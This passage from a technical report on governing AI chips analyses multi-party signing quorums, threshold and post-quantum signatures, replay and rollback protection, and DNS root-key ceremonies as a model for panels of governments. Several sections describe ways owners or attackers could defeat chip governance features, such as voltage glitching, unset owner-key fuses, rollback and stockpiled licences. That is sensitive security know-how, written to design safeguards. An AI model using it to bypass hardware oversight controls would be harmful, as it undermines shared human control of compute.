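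Different commands can have different quorums, so a scheme can combine the two approaches. In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, every approver must sign a new ruleset, but a smaller share, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. For example, a supermajority might require developers to report training runs above a threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. A simple majority could then move the threshold within that range as technology changed. A hostile group with only a simple majority could not set the threshold outside the range.

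A low quorum can be risky even for a routine extension. If one signature is enough, any approver could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres.

### Theft and loss

The quorum also affects how well the scheme withstands stolen or lost keys. Thieves can issue a command if they steal at least *k* keys. The signers can't issue one if they lose *n* − *k* + 1 keys, which is also the number of signers who can block a command by refusing to sign.

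Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and, separately, a 5% chance of being lost, and that what happens to one key does not affect the others. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the rates for such a scheme. If *p* is the chance for each key, the chance that the same thing happens to at least *m* of the *n* keys is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *p*ʲ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

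where the sum runs from *j* = *m* to *j* = *n*, and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* keys out of *n*. For theft, *m* is *k*, and for loss it is *n* − *k* + 1. Under a 2-of-3 rule, both of these are 2, so both chances are 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.73%.

| Rule | Thieves reach the quorum | The quorum becomes unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
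| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |

A 3-of-3 rule is very secure against theft, but it is almost three times as likely to fail through loss as a single key. Moving from 2 of 3 to 3 of 5 makes both theft and loss about six times less likely. Moving from 3 of 5 to 5 of 7 makes theft much less likely again, but makes losing the quorum about three times as likely. The choice between 3 of 5 and 5 of 7 depends on whether a forged activation would be worse than a feature that nobody could ever activate.

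These benefits depend on the new signers being careful. Suppose a 2-of-3 panel expands to 3 of 5, but each of the two new signers has a 20% chance that its key is stolen. The chance that thieves get enough keys to reach the quorum is 0.81%, slightly higher than with the original three signers.

They also depend on independence. Take the 3-of-5 rule again, but suppose that two of the signers use the same vault, so that any theft or accident affects both keys. There is a 5% chance that thieves get this pair, and they then need at least one of the other three keys, which has a chance of 14.26%. If they do not get the pair, they need all three of the others:

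0.05 × 0.1426 + 0.95 × 0.05³ = 0.00725

If two of the five keys share a vault, the chance of theft is about 0.73%, the same as for 2 of 3 with independent signers. The chance of losing the quorum also rises to 0.73%, so sharing the vault cancels the whole benefit of adding two signers. If three of the five keys shared a vault, the chance of theft would be 5%, the same as with a single key.

The same reasoning applies to signers who always act together for political reasons. If one government controls three of the five signers, anyone who can persuade or threaten that government can get a quorum.

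### A worked example with five signers

In a hypothetical panel, three blocs of states (A, B and C), a regulator and a manufacturer each hold one key. Suppose at first that the regulator and the manufacturer are both based in bloc A and would sign, or refuse to sign, if A told them to. This resembles the position of BIS and Nvidia, which are both in the United States.

A controls three of the five keys, so under a 3-of-5 rule it can activate the features without B or C. It can also block any activation, because B and C have only two keys between them. A would therefore hold all the power on a panel that appears to represent three blocs.

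If the quorum were raised to four, A would need another party to sign, but it could still block activation alone. Requiring all five signatures would give B and C vetoes too, and there would be a 22.6% chance that lost keys would make activation impossible.

Another option is to require signatures from different groups. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a chip's approval logic can include rules more complex than a count of signatures. For this panel, the rule could require signatures from at least two of the three blocs and from either the regulator or the manufacturer. The blocs would give political consent, while the regulator would confirm that the command was lawful or the manufacturer would confirm that it was technically sound.

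Thieves would need two bloc keys (a 0.725% chance) and at least one of the keys held by the regulator and the manufacturer (a 9.75% chance). Multiplying these gives about a 0.07% chance that thieves could reach the quorum. The quorum would become unreachable if two blocs lost their keys or if the regulator and the manufacturer both lost theirs, and the chance of either happening is 0.97%.

This rule prevents A from activating the features alone, but A could still block activation by telling both the regulator and the manufacturer to refuse. To remove that veto, the panel could replace A's regulator with one from B. The table compares the two arrangements. Its theft and loss figures assume that all five signers store their keys separately, even when one bloc can give orders to several of them.

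| Rule | Regulator and manufacturer both under A | Regulator under B, manufacturer under A | Thieves reach the quorum | The quorum becomes unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 5 | A can activate alone or block alone | No bloc can activate or block alone | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Any 4 of 5 | A can block alone | A can block alone, and so can B | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| All 5 | Any bloc can block alone | Any bloc can block alone | 0.00003% | 22.6% |
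| 2 of 3 blocs, plus the regulator or the manufacturer | A can block alone | No bloc can activate or block alone | 0.07% | 0.97% |

When B controls the regulator, the 3-of-5 rule and the mixed rule give the blocs the same powers. Any two blocs can activate the features, but no single bloc can activate them or prevent activation. The 3-of-5 rule is about one-eighth as likely as the mixed rule to fail because of lost keys.

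The mixed rule still seems the better choice for a one-off activation, because it is less vulnerable to a signer later losing its independence. If A gained influence over B's regulator, the 3-of-5 rule would let A activate the features alone. Under the mixed rule, A would gain only the power to block activation. The 3-of-5 rule would also let the regulator, the manufacturer and bloc C activate the features when neither A nor B had used its own key.

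For renewals, where a veto could stop the chips, the panel could let any two blocs extend the existing rules without the regulator or the manufacturer. No single bloc could then stop the chips or secretly keep old rules in force for its own data centres. The chances of theft and loss would both be 0.73%, as in any 2-of-3 rule.

Changing the list of signers is harder to arrange. If any four signatures were enough, A and B could use their four keys to remove C. Bloc C would therefore have good reason to insist that such a change require approval from all three blocs and either the regulator or the manufacturer. But there would then be a 14.5% chance of losing the quorum, mainly because losing any one bloc's key would be enough. The remaining signers couldn't replace that key, because replacing it would itself change the list. Each bloc could keep a backup copy of its key, but thieves could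 then steal it from either of two places.

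## Building the signature check into the chip

Once a panel has agreed on a rule, such as requiring 3 of 5 signatures, the chip needs a way to enforce it. The chip could check several ordinary signatures and count them. The signers could instead hold shares of a single key that only a quorum can use, or keep an ordinary key inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs without revealing its key. This section relies on published specifications and arithmetic.

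### Counting separate signatures

With a signature list, every signer has its own pair of keys, and the chip stores all *n* public keys and the number *k*. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of the flexHEG reports, the engineering volume, give pseudocode for the check. The chip receives an update file and a list of signatures, each labelled with a signer's name. It then follows these steps:

1. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the file and start an empty set of approved signers.
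2. Take the next signature. Skip it if its label does not match an authorised signer.
3. Skip it if that signer is already in the set.
4. Otherwise, check the signature against that signer's public key, and add the signer to the set if it is valid.
5. Accept the update as soon as the set contains *k* signers. If the list runs out first, reject the update.

Step 3 ensures that the chip counts each signer only once. Without it, a manufacturer could satisfy a 3-of-5 rule alone by attaching three copies of its own signature. Checking for identical signatures would not be enough, because a Schnorr signer can produce many different valid signatures on the same file by picking a new random number each time.

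The chip counts a signer only after one of that signer's signatures has passed the check. If it instead checked only the first signature under each name, anyone who handled the message could block it by putting an invalid signature under each signer's name at the top of the list.

The pseudocode leaves other precautions to the designer. It detects duplicates by label, so a signer whose key appeared under two labels would count twice. Whoever loads the keys must make sure they are all different. The chip must also protect the stored value of *k*, because an attacker who changed it from three to one would need only one signature.

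Designers could enforce a mixed rule, such as requiring signatures from two of three blocs and from either the regulator or the manufacturer, by changing only the test that the chip applies to the set of signatures.

### An existing check with two parties

Some data-centre chips can already require signatures from two organisations. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open-source root of trust that manufacturers can build into processors, including AI accelerators. Caliptra's own firmware needs signatures from the vendor, which makes the chip, and from the chip's owner.

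The firmware file contains the vendor's and the owner's public keys and signatures. When the chip powers on, its permanent boot code hashes each party's keys and compares the result with a hash stored in fuses, which are memory bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The code then confirms that the vendor has not revoked the key in use, checks both signatures and compares the firmware's version number with a minimum. This is in effect a signature list with a 2-of-2 rule.

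The chip fully enforces the rule only after the hash of the owner's key is in the fuses. If those fuses are all zero, the chip skips the comparison and checks the owner's signature against whatever owner key came with the file. Anyone with vendor-signed firmware could then add their own key and sign with it. The chip reports the owner key in its attestations, so an outsider could notice the substitution, but the firmware would still run. A chip with a dormant governance feature should instead reject every activation message until its signer list is complete.

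Caliptra shows that a chip's boot code can check signatures from two separate organisations, and extending this to five mainly takes more storage and a counter. Its pair of signers would not suit governance, though, because an owner who wanted a meter to stay off could refuse to sign.

The final step, where the chip accepts or rejects the signatures, is a weak point in any such check. An attacker can try to make the chip skip this step by briefly disturbing its supply voltage, which engineers call glitching. CHIPS Alliance recommends making critical decisions redundantly, checking fuse values for errors before using them, and monitoring the chip's environment. Its threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package, which a well-funded data-centre owner might attempt.

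### Splitting a key into shares

With a threshold signature, the chip stores one public key and checks one signature. Each signer holds a share of the matching private key, and any *k* signers can produce a valid signature together.

The method builds on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 5, and uses the line 7 + 5*x*, whose value at *x* = 0 is the secret. All the arithmetic is modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13. The three people receive the line's values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3:

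- Person 1 gets 7 + 5 = 12.
- Person 2 gets 7 + 10 = 17, which is 4 modulo 13.
- Person 3 gets 7 + 15 = 22, which is 9 modulo 13.

Persons 1 and 3 can recover the secret from their shares, 12 and 9. Between *x* = 1 and *x* = 3, the line changes by 9 − 12 = −3, which is 10 modulo 13. This change covers two steps, so the slope is 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Going back one step from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 gives the secret, 12 − 5 = 7.

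A single share reveals nothing about the secret. Person 1 knows that the line passes through 12 at *x* = 1, but each of the 13 possible secrets has exactly one line through that point. To require three people, the dealer would use a parabola, which takes three points to determine. A rule that needs *k* people uses a curve of degree *k* − 1. Real systems replace 13 with a number about 76 digits long.

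### Signing without assembling the key

If persons 1 and 3 had to reconstruct the key every time they signed, whoever did the calculation could keep a copy. They can avoid reconstructing it because the key is a weighted sum of their shares. For persons 1 and 3 the weights are 8 and 6, and 8 × 12 + 6 × 9 = 150, which is 7 modulo 13. The weights depend only on who takes part, so each person can multiply their share by their weight in private.

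The number *s* = *r* + *cx* in a Schnorr signature is a sum too, so signers who hold shares of the private key *x* can build it from separate pieces. Each signer *i* picks a random number *r*ᵢ and publishes *g* raised to that power. Multiplying the published values gives *R*, which everyone needs in order to compute the hash *c*. Each signer then returns

*s*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *c* · *w*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the signer's weight and *x*ᵢ is its share. The pieces add up to an ordinary signature.

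Suppose persons 1 and 3 pick the random numbers 2 and 6, and *c* is 3. Person 1 returns 2 + 3 × 8 × 12 = 290, which is 4 modulo 13. Person 3 returns 6 + 3 × 6 × 9 = 168, which is 12 modulo 13. The sum is 16, or 3 modulo 13. Neither person has computed the whole key, which is 7. Someone who knew the key and used the random number 8 would have got the same answer, because 8 + 3 × 7 = 29 is also 3 modulo 13.

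The dealer in this example still knew the secret. Distributed key generation removes the dealer by having each person choose a line of their own. Suppose person 1 chooses 2 + *x*, person 2 chooses 4 + 3*x* and person 3 chooses 1 + *x*. Each person privately sends the others the values of their line at the others' positions. Person 1 then has 3, 7 and 2, which add up to a share of 12. The other two get shares of 4 and 9 (modulo 13). The three lines add up to 7 + 5*x*, so the secret is 7, but nobody has seen it. To make the public key, each person publishes *g* raised to their own starting number (2, 4 or 1), and they multiply the results.

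*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a protocol for this kind of signing. It was published as RFC 9591, an internet research document, not a formal standard. In the first round, each signer sends a coordinator two values, each *g* raised to a fresh random number. In the second, the coordinator sends everyone the message and all these values, and each signer returns its piece of the signature.

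The second random number protects against forgery. Each signer multiplies it by a hash of the message and of everyone's published values before adding it to the first. This ties the signer's piece of the signature to that message and that group of signers. In earlier schemes, an attacker could open many signing sessions at once and combine the pieces into a signature on a message that nobody had approved. Signers must also delete their random numbers after use, because reusing them can reveal the key.

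The coordinator learns no secrets, but it can refuse to do its job. One misbehaving signer can also spoil an attempt by sending a bad piece. The coordinator can identify that signer by checking each piece separately, then try again with another signer. Under a 3-of-5 rule, signing can still succeed if two signers are saboteurs.

FROST can produce signatures that any ordinary checker for Ed25519, a widely used Schnorr-type scheme, will accept. The signature is 64 bytes however many people sign. A chip that already checks Ed25519 signatures would need no new circuitry. Caliptra uses ECDSA, so its signers would need a different threshold protocol.

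Connolly and colleagues specify how a trusted dealer can create the key shares, but they leave distributed key generation to other documents. The choice between the two methods matters because a dealer who kept a copy of the key could sign alone, and the chip could not distinguish that signature from one the parties made together.

### Locking one key in an HSM

A hardware security module can enforce a quorum with an ordinary private key. The module generates the key and issues a smart card to each of *n* custodians. To sign a message, *k* custodians insert their cards and enter their PINs. The module counts the cards, signs the message and locks the key again.

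The whole key exists inside the module and in every backup. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, because chips that need licences would permanently stop working if someone destroyed every copy. But each backup is another target for thieves, and anyone who breaks into a module can sign without the cards.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four hardware security modules (HSMs) with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US security standard for these devices. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. It was unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. A state that hosts the module can also seize it and take as long as it needs to try to break it, so a single HSM is a poor choice for a panel of rival governments. HSMs are more useful for protecting each signer's own key in a signature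 list.

### Comparing the three constructions

| | Signature list | Threshold signature | Key in an HSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip stores | *n* public keys, or a hash of them, and *k* | One public key | One public key |
| What the chip computes | At least *k* signature checks and a count | One signature check | One signature check |
| What enforces the quorum | The chip | The way the signers share the key | The HSM |
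| Whether the chip can see who signed | Yes | No | No |
| How a signer is replaced | Every chip needs a new list | The signers make new shares for the same public key | The HSM issues a new card |
| Whether a whole joint key exists in one place | No, because there is no joint key | Not if the signers generated it together | Yes |

A signature list lets buyers inspect the rule. If the design is open, a foreign customer can check which five keys the chip accepts and that it requires signatures from three of them. With the other two constructions, the chip contains one public key, and the chip would look the same if a single official held the whole private key. The customer would have to trust either the people who set up the key or a witnessed key ceremony.

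Threshold signatures also make it harder to hold signers responsible. In the example above, persons 1 and 3 could pool their shares, work out the line and calculate that person 2's share is 4. They could then sign in person 2's name. Any *k* signers who pool their shares can do this, so even a complete record of the signing session would not prove who took part. The panel could ask each member to sign a separate record with a personal key, but the chip would not enforce this.

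A threshold scheme makes it easier to replace signers because the chips don't need to change. But old shares still work together, so three former members of a 3-of-5 panel who kept theirs could produce a valid signature.

Designers can combine the two approaches. For example, a bloc of smaller states could use a threshold signature for its single entry in a signature list. For a panel of about five rival governments, a signature list seems the best basis because it lets all of them inspect the rule and requires little extra data.

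### Preparing for quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate private keys from public ones in RSA, ECDSA and Schnorr schemes, including FROST. An attacker could then forge the signature of every member of the panel. Designers have to consider this before manufacture because chips stay in use for years and their public keys may be permanent.

ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, is the main quantum-resistant replacement. Caliptra supports its largest version, ML-DSA-87, as well as LMS, an older scheme that relies only on hash functions. The table gives sizes in bytes. The Ed25519 figures come from the FROST specification and the others from Caliptra's.

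| | Ed25519 | LMS | ML-DSA-87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signature | 64 | 1,620 | 4,627 |
| One public key | 32 | 48 | 2,592 |
| Signatures from five signers | 320 | 8,100 | 23,135 |
| Public keys of five signers | 160 | 240 | 12,960 |

An ML-DSA-87 signature is about 72 times as large as an Ed25519 signature. ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, has signatures about half the size of ML-DSA-87's. But even five ML-DSA-87 signatures and five public keys would take up only 36 of the 128 kilobytes in Caliptra's buffer for incoming messages. Instead of storing the keys permanently, the chip can store a 48-byte hash of all five and receive the keys with each message, as Caliptra does.

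LMS has much smaller keys, but each key can sign only a limited number of messages. With the settings that CHIPS Alliance chose, the limit is 2¹⁵, or 32,768, enough for weekly authorisations for more than 600 years. In Petrie's scheme of individual licences, which could require each signer to produce 23,000 signatures a second, a key would run out in under two seconds. An LMS signer must also track which parts of its key it has used, because using the same part twice can allow forgeries. Restoring an HSM from an old backup could cause such reuse.

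Quantum-resistant schemes are newer and may have undiscovered flaws. Chip designers therefore often combine them with older schemes, so that a forger has to break both. Caliptra supports an ECDSA signature alongside an LMS or ML-DSA signature from each party. OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, pairs ECDSA with a hash-based scheme called SLH-DSA, according to its *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* documentation.

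Petrie also proposes that some of the security blocks in an AI chip use no public-key cryptography. In one version, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and a licence must contain 50 of them, selected by a random number. After five years of monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know about half of the bits and could guess the rest of a licence in 2²⁵ attempts, which would take about a year at one attempt a second. Control over licensing is harder to share among several signers in this design, because anyone who holds the secret bits can issue licences. Each signer would need a separate set of bits in every block.

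Threshold versions of ML-DSA are less mature than ML-DSA itself. An ML-DSA signer generates candidate signatures and throws away any that would leak information about the key. A group of signers has to do this without revealing the rejected candidates to one another.

One proposed solution, TALUS, is among the talks listed in NIST's *TCPT2*, the programme of a July 2026 workshop. Its developers report that three of five signers can produce a signature in about 4 milliseconds, or 1.5 milliseconds with trusted hardware. Any standard ML-DSA checker accepts the signature. But the developers revised their slides in September to address an attack that could recover the private key in an earlier version of the scheme.

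NIST is collecting proposals like this one but has not standardised any. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited teams to submit designs whose output is interchangeable with that of ordinary schemes. By the end of the third round of talks in October, NIST had received 60 preliminary plans, including FROST, three threshold versions of ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS) and a threshold hash-based scheme called Haystack. NIST has not yet confirmed the deadlines for full submissions. A public analysis will follow, and it may lead only to recommendations for further work.

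A manufacturer that wants quantum resistance now can use a list of ordinary ML-DSA signatures. The same checking circuit could later accept threshold ML-DSA signatures, but the chip would need the group's public key, which does not exist until the signers have generated their key shares.

### What the message has to contain

Valid signatures show that the signers approved a message, but not that it is meant for this chip or that it is still current. Suppose a panel signs a message that turns on metering for every chip of a certain model. It might contain these fields:

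| Field | Example | What the chip checks |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Turn on metering | The signatures satisfy the quorum for this type of command |
| Target | All chips of model X | The chip's own model or identity number matches |
| Serial number | 41 | The number is higher than that of any message already accepted |
| Minimum firmware version | 12 | The installed firmware is version 12 or later |
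| Expiry | 1 March 2028 | The date has not passed |

The signatures have to cover all of these fields. In the flexHEG pseudocode, the signers sign only a hash of the update file, so anyone could alter information sent alongside the file. The message needs a target even when the signers intend to activate every chip eventually. If they tested a message without a target on ten laboratory chips, anyone who copied that message could use it to activate all the others.

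The serial number, like the licence number in Petrie's firmware design, prevents replay, the reuse of a genuine message. Suppose the panel activates metering with message 41, deactivates it with message 42 and reactivates it with message 43. Without serial numbers, an owner could load message 42 again and switch the meter off.

The chip has to store the highest number it has accepted in memory that an owner cannot reset to a lower value. Fuses are suitable, but they run out. Caliptra sets aside 128 fuse bits for a firmware version number, which weekly messages would exhaust in about two and a half years if each used one bit. Petrie estimates that daily licences over five years would take about 2,000 bits of similar one-time memory. Petrie also notes that writing these bits requires a high voltage from outside the security block, which an attacker might cut off. A careful design would confirm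 that the bit had changed before acting on the message.

The version number prevents rollback, in which an owner reinstalls old firmware that has a known flaw or lacks the meter. The old firmware has genuine signatures, so a signature check alone would not block it. Caliptra compares the firmware's version number with a minimum stored in fuses. It also has a fuse that turns this protection off, for products that prevent rollback elsewhere. In a chip with governance features, an owner who could set that fuse could reinstall firmware from before the features were activated.

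Blocking old firmware doesn't force anyone to install new firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each operating licence specify a minimum firmware version. A chip with older firmware would then stop working.

An expiry date is only as reliable as the chip's clock. A real-time clock needs a battery to keep running when the chip has no power. A counter of processor cycles needs no battery, but it stops whenever the chip does, so an owner could leave chips idle to save up permitted computing time. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to discourage this.

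An unreliable clock is a bigger problem under standing authorisation, because an owner who stops the clock can run the chip indefinitely on one licence. Under one-off activation, the only risk is that the chip accepts an expired activation message. The signers could cancel an unused activation by sending a message with a higher serial number, but only on chips that receive it.

### Permanent or replaceable keys

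Petrie would build the public keys into the circuit so that nobody could load the wrong ones after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. But all chips made from the same masks (the templates used to print circuits) would then have the same keys. Petrie separately suggests using different keys for different batches, which would then require a new mask for each batch. The manufacturer also could not replace a stolen key in chips it had already sold.

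Carmakers face the same problem over a longer period. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) notes that vehicles stay in use for 10 to 20 years, while cryptographic methods and threats change. The boot code and root keys in a vehicle's security modules are often permanent, which makes them hard to tamper with but also hard to adapt.

In Caliptra, the vendor's hash in the fuses covers up to four ECDSA keys, and the vendor can revoke any of them by setting a fuse. A governance panel could use a similar compromise, with each member having a spare key in the chip from the start. The spares could replace stolen keys, but they would not allow a new member to join.

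According to OpenTitan, the permanent memory of its chips contains the public keys of the "Silicon Creator", the company responsible for manufacturing the chip, while the keys of the "Silicon Owner" can change. Either the creator or the current owner must endorse a new owner's keys, according to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*.

A governance scheme could copy this structure by keeping permanent root keys used only to approve changes to the signer list. The signers would use other keys for everyday commands and could store the private root keys offline. If one company could approve changes alone, it could replace every signer, so the root keys would need their own quorum rule. A company would have the same power if its ordinary firmware key could replace the code that checks signatures.

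Making the checking code permanent would remove that danger, but then nobody could repair a flaw in it. Petrie and Aarne raise this problem for any baseline ruleset that the signers cannot revoke, because a vulnerability would remain unless users agreed to install a fix.

### The cost in silicon

In a design with one central check, such as flexHEG's guarantee processor, the check can run as software on a small processor core. Adding signers then requires more memory and a little more time, but no new circuits.

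Signature checking takes more transistors if thousands of security blocks each do their own. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, mainly because a compact ECDSA circuit has roughly 9,000 logic gates with four transistors each. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

This estimate assumes that each block checks one signature. To require signatures from any three of five parties, a block could run its circuit three times and store four more public keys. At 256 bits per key and about one transistor per bit, the extra keys would add roughly 1,000 transistors. If each block instead had three circuits running in parallel, 10,000 blocks would take up about 1.5% of the chip.

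Quantum-resistant keys would require a larger block. Five ML-DSA-87 public keys contain about 104,000 bits, so storing them would take more transistors than Petrie's entire ECDSA block. The block could store a hash of the keys instead, but it would then need working memory to receive the keys and signatures, and a larger circuit to check them.

A threshold signature would keep the blocks simple, because each would store one key and check one signature. The work would shift to the signers, who would have to exchange messages for every licence. That would be easy for a few signatures a week, but much harder if every block needed its own licences.

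## Creating the keys and keeping them safe

The signers have to keep their private keys secret and usable for as long as the chips last, whichever signature check the chips use. No panel of governments has done this for AI chips. The best-documented model is the key that secures the internet's domain name system. The key's operator publishes its rules and a record of every use.

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, lists the top-level domains, such as .org and .uk. Verisign, an American company, signs that list every day with one key, and a second key, the root key signing key (KSK), is used to sign Verisign's. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, store the KSK's public half, much as an AI chip would store the signers' public keys. A thief with the private half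 could sign forged addresses that resolvers would accept. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), a service that the Californian non-profit ICANN runs through an affiliate, looks after the KSK.

### Who can use the root key

IANA keeps the private key in HSMs at two guarded sites, one in El Segundo, California, and the other in Culpeper, Virginia. It held *Root KSK Ceremony 58* in El Segundo in July 2025 and *Root KSK Ceremony 59* in Culpeper that November.

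People from outside the organisation share control. Each site has seven Crypto Officers, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to activate an HSM. Another seven people, the Recovery Key Share Holders, each hold a share of the key that encrypts the backups, and five of them could restore the KSK from a backup if every HSM failed. None of these 21 people may be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* shows that they come from 17 countries and that four have served since 2010.

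According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each Crypto Officer brings a physical key that opens a safe deposit box at the site. The box contains a smart card, and the HSM needs three officers' cards, inserted one at a time. The officers do not hold any part of the KSK. IANA's published policy sets the PIN of every card to 11223344, so the protection comes from the boxes, safes and witnesses. Publishing the PIN also prevents it from being forgotten, which would be an advantage for a card that might lie unused for ten years.

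IANA normally uses the key four times a year, in scripted and witnessed sessions called key ceremonies. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists at least 13 people for each: three Crypto Officers, two administrators, two internal witnesses, two people who open the safes, a security manager, a systems administrator, an outside auditor and a representative of Verisign. IANA tries to have a fourth officer there in case one cannot take part. Most ceremonies take three to four hours, though the first took about eight, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. Anyone can read the draft script beforehand and watch the ceremony live, and IANA films it for its auditors. An outside firm audits the whole operation every year, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Document Management Procedure* (2025).

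An internal witness records every departure from the script, and departures are common even after years of practice. A Crypto Officer writing for LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry, described the 57th ceremony, in April 2025, as the first in two years without any.

The officers could not stop IANA from using the key in an emergency. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes if the officers cannot come and a signing deadline is close. If both sites are out of reach, staff can create a temporary key elsewhere. They have to film what they do, so the three-of-seven rule makes secret use difficult, but it still depends on the good faith of whoever controls the building. Emergency access is reasonable for domain names because a missed deadline would make websites unreachable. If a panel of rival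 governments shared a vault, the host could use the same kind of access to activate the features alone.

### Generating a key and proving it was done honestly

IANA's HSMs generate each new KSK internally, at a ceremony planned in advance. The people present can check that the administrator follows the script and that the published public key is the one the HSM produced, but they cannot see how the HSM chose its random numbers. If the HSM's maker had rigged those numbers, the key would look normal but the maker could calculate it. An honest mistake can also make keys insecure. In 2017 researchers found that certified security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon had been generating RSA keys weak enough to break.

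With a signature list, each government can generate its own key at home, in an HSM it trusts. The other signers still care how well it does this, because a key that an attacker can calculate is as bad as a stolen one. A signer could combine random numbers from two devices made by different manufacturers, so that an attacker would have to predict both.

The other signers also need evidence that the government holds the private key. They can send the government a fresh random number and check its signature on a message containing that number. IANA's policy similarly requires that anyone checking a new public key be able to obtain proof that the operator holds the private key.

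No key-generation ceremony can prove that nobody kept a second copy of a key. If each party signs with its own key, a secret copy gives a signer no extra power, since it can already sign with the original. A secret copy of a whole joint key is much more dangerous because its holder could sign alone, so rival governments would want to generate a joint key as separate shares.

### Storing the key and its backups

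After generating a key, IANA follows these steps before using it:

1. Staff copy the key, in encrypted form, onto two smart cards or backup HSMs for each site, including the site where they generated it.
2. They seal the copies in signed, tamper-evident bags.
3. Trusted employees carry the bags to the two sites.
4. IANA puts the key into service only after every copy is in its safe.

If anyone loses track of a bag on the way, IANA treats the key as compromised and never uses it. This does little harm because no resolver depends on the key yet. A chip manufacturer should be at least as strict, and should not put the public keys into chips until each signer has backed up and tested its private key. If a bag were lost after the manufacturer had put the public key into a million chips, the panel would have a signer it could not trust or remove.

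The Recovery Key Share Holders keep their cards outside the sites, for example in a bank deposit box. Once a year, each sends IANA a photograph of the card next to a secret phrase that IANA supplied. The photograph shows that the holder still has the card, but not that a machine can still read it. If more than one share goes missing, IANA starts planning to split the recovery key again. With two gone, restoring a backup would need all five remaining holders.

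A government could divide control of its own key in the same way, perhaps among officials from a ministry, a court and the legislature. But if three of five governments must sign, and each needs three of its own officers, at least nine people have to act. IANA commits to being able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. That might be fast enough to turn on a meter after a treaty vote, but a government would need officers on call near its vault to respond to an AI emergency within hours.

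### Getting the right public keys into every chip

A wrong public key in a chip could be worse than a missing one, because someone at the factory who replaced a signer's public key with their own would gain that signer's vote. To guard against such substitutions, IANA's policy requires a way to check the KSK's public half through a separate channel.

The five representatives on a panel could exchange public keys in person, assemble the list and publish its hash with a signature from each of them. The manufacturer would then make some test chips, and each signer would confirm that the chips accepted the signer's own signature and rejected one from a key not on the list. Mass production would begin only after these checks. Chips could include the hash of their signer list in attestations, so that buyers could compare it with the published one. A compromised chip could report a false hash, so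 the signers would also need independent audits of finished chips.

### Rehearsing with a key that nobody uses

IANA uses the KSK every quarter, so it would probably discover a fault within months. But the key to a dormant feature might sit in a vault for years. In that time, a card could become unreadable, the only person who knew a password could retire, or an HSM's battery could run down, which causes many HSMs to erase their keys.

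Suppose each of five keys has a 3% chance per year of failing without anyone noticing. After ten years without a test, the chance that a given key has failed is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. Under a 3-of-5 rule, there is about a 12% chance that at least three have failed and nobody can activate the feature. If the signers test every key once a year and repair any that have failed, the chance that too few keys work at any given time is at most about 0.03%. The 3% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the failures are independent and that the backups work.

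A rehearsal should not produce anything that could activate a chip. Each signer could sign a message that contains a fresh random number from the other signers and is marked as a test so that chips would reject it. The signature would show that the key worked that day. Less often, a full quorum could sign an activation message addressed to a few laboratory chips by identity number, which would also test whether the feature turned on.

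Rare procedures also need practice. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, a list of past and planned events, shows that staff tested the destruction of an HSM in February 2018, 15 months before they first destroyed any for real.

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unplanned test of the system. Between mid-February 2020 and mid-October 2021, IANA held only two ceremonies, in April 2020 and February 2021. At each, it produced nine months' worth of signatures instead of the usual three. Two weeks before the first, it had changed its policy to allow signing further in advance, and it stored the extra signatures until Verisign needed them. Some officers took part remotely, and ordinary in-person ceremonies resumed only in 2022 (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*).

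Signing in advance would also keep AI chips running under standing authorisation. A panel could sign 13 weekly authorisations in one session every quarter, or 39 if it expected trouble. But owners who received them all at once would have a stockpile, as with Petrie's licences. The signers could instead lock up the signed messages and release one a week, although whoever held the messages could release them early or withhold them. Signing an activation message in advance would be riskier, because anyone who stole that one file could turn the feature on.

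### Replacing ageing equipment

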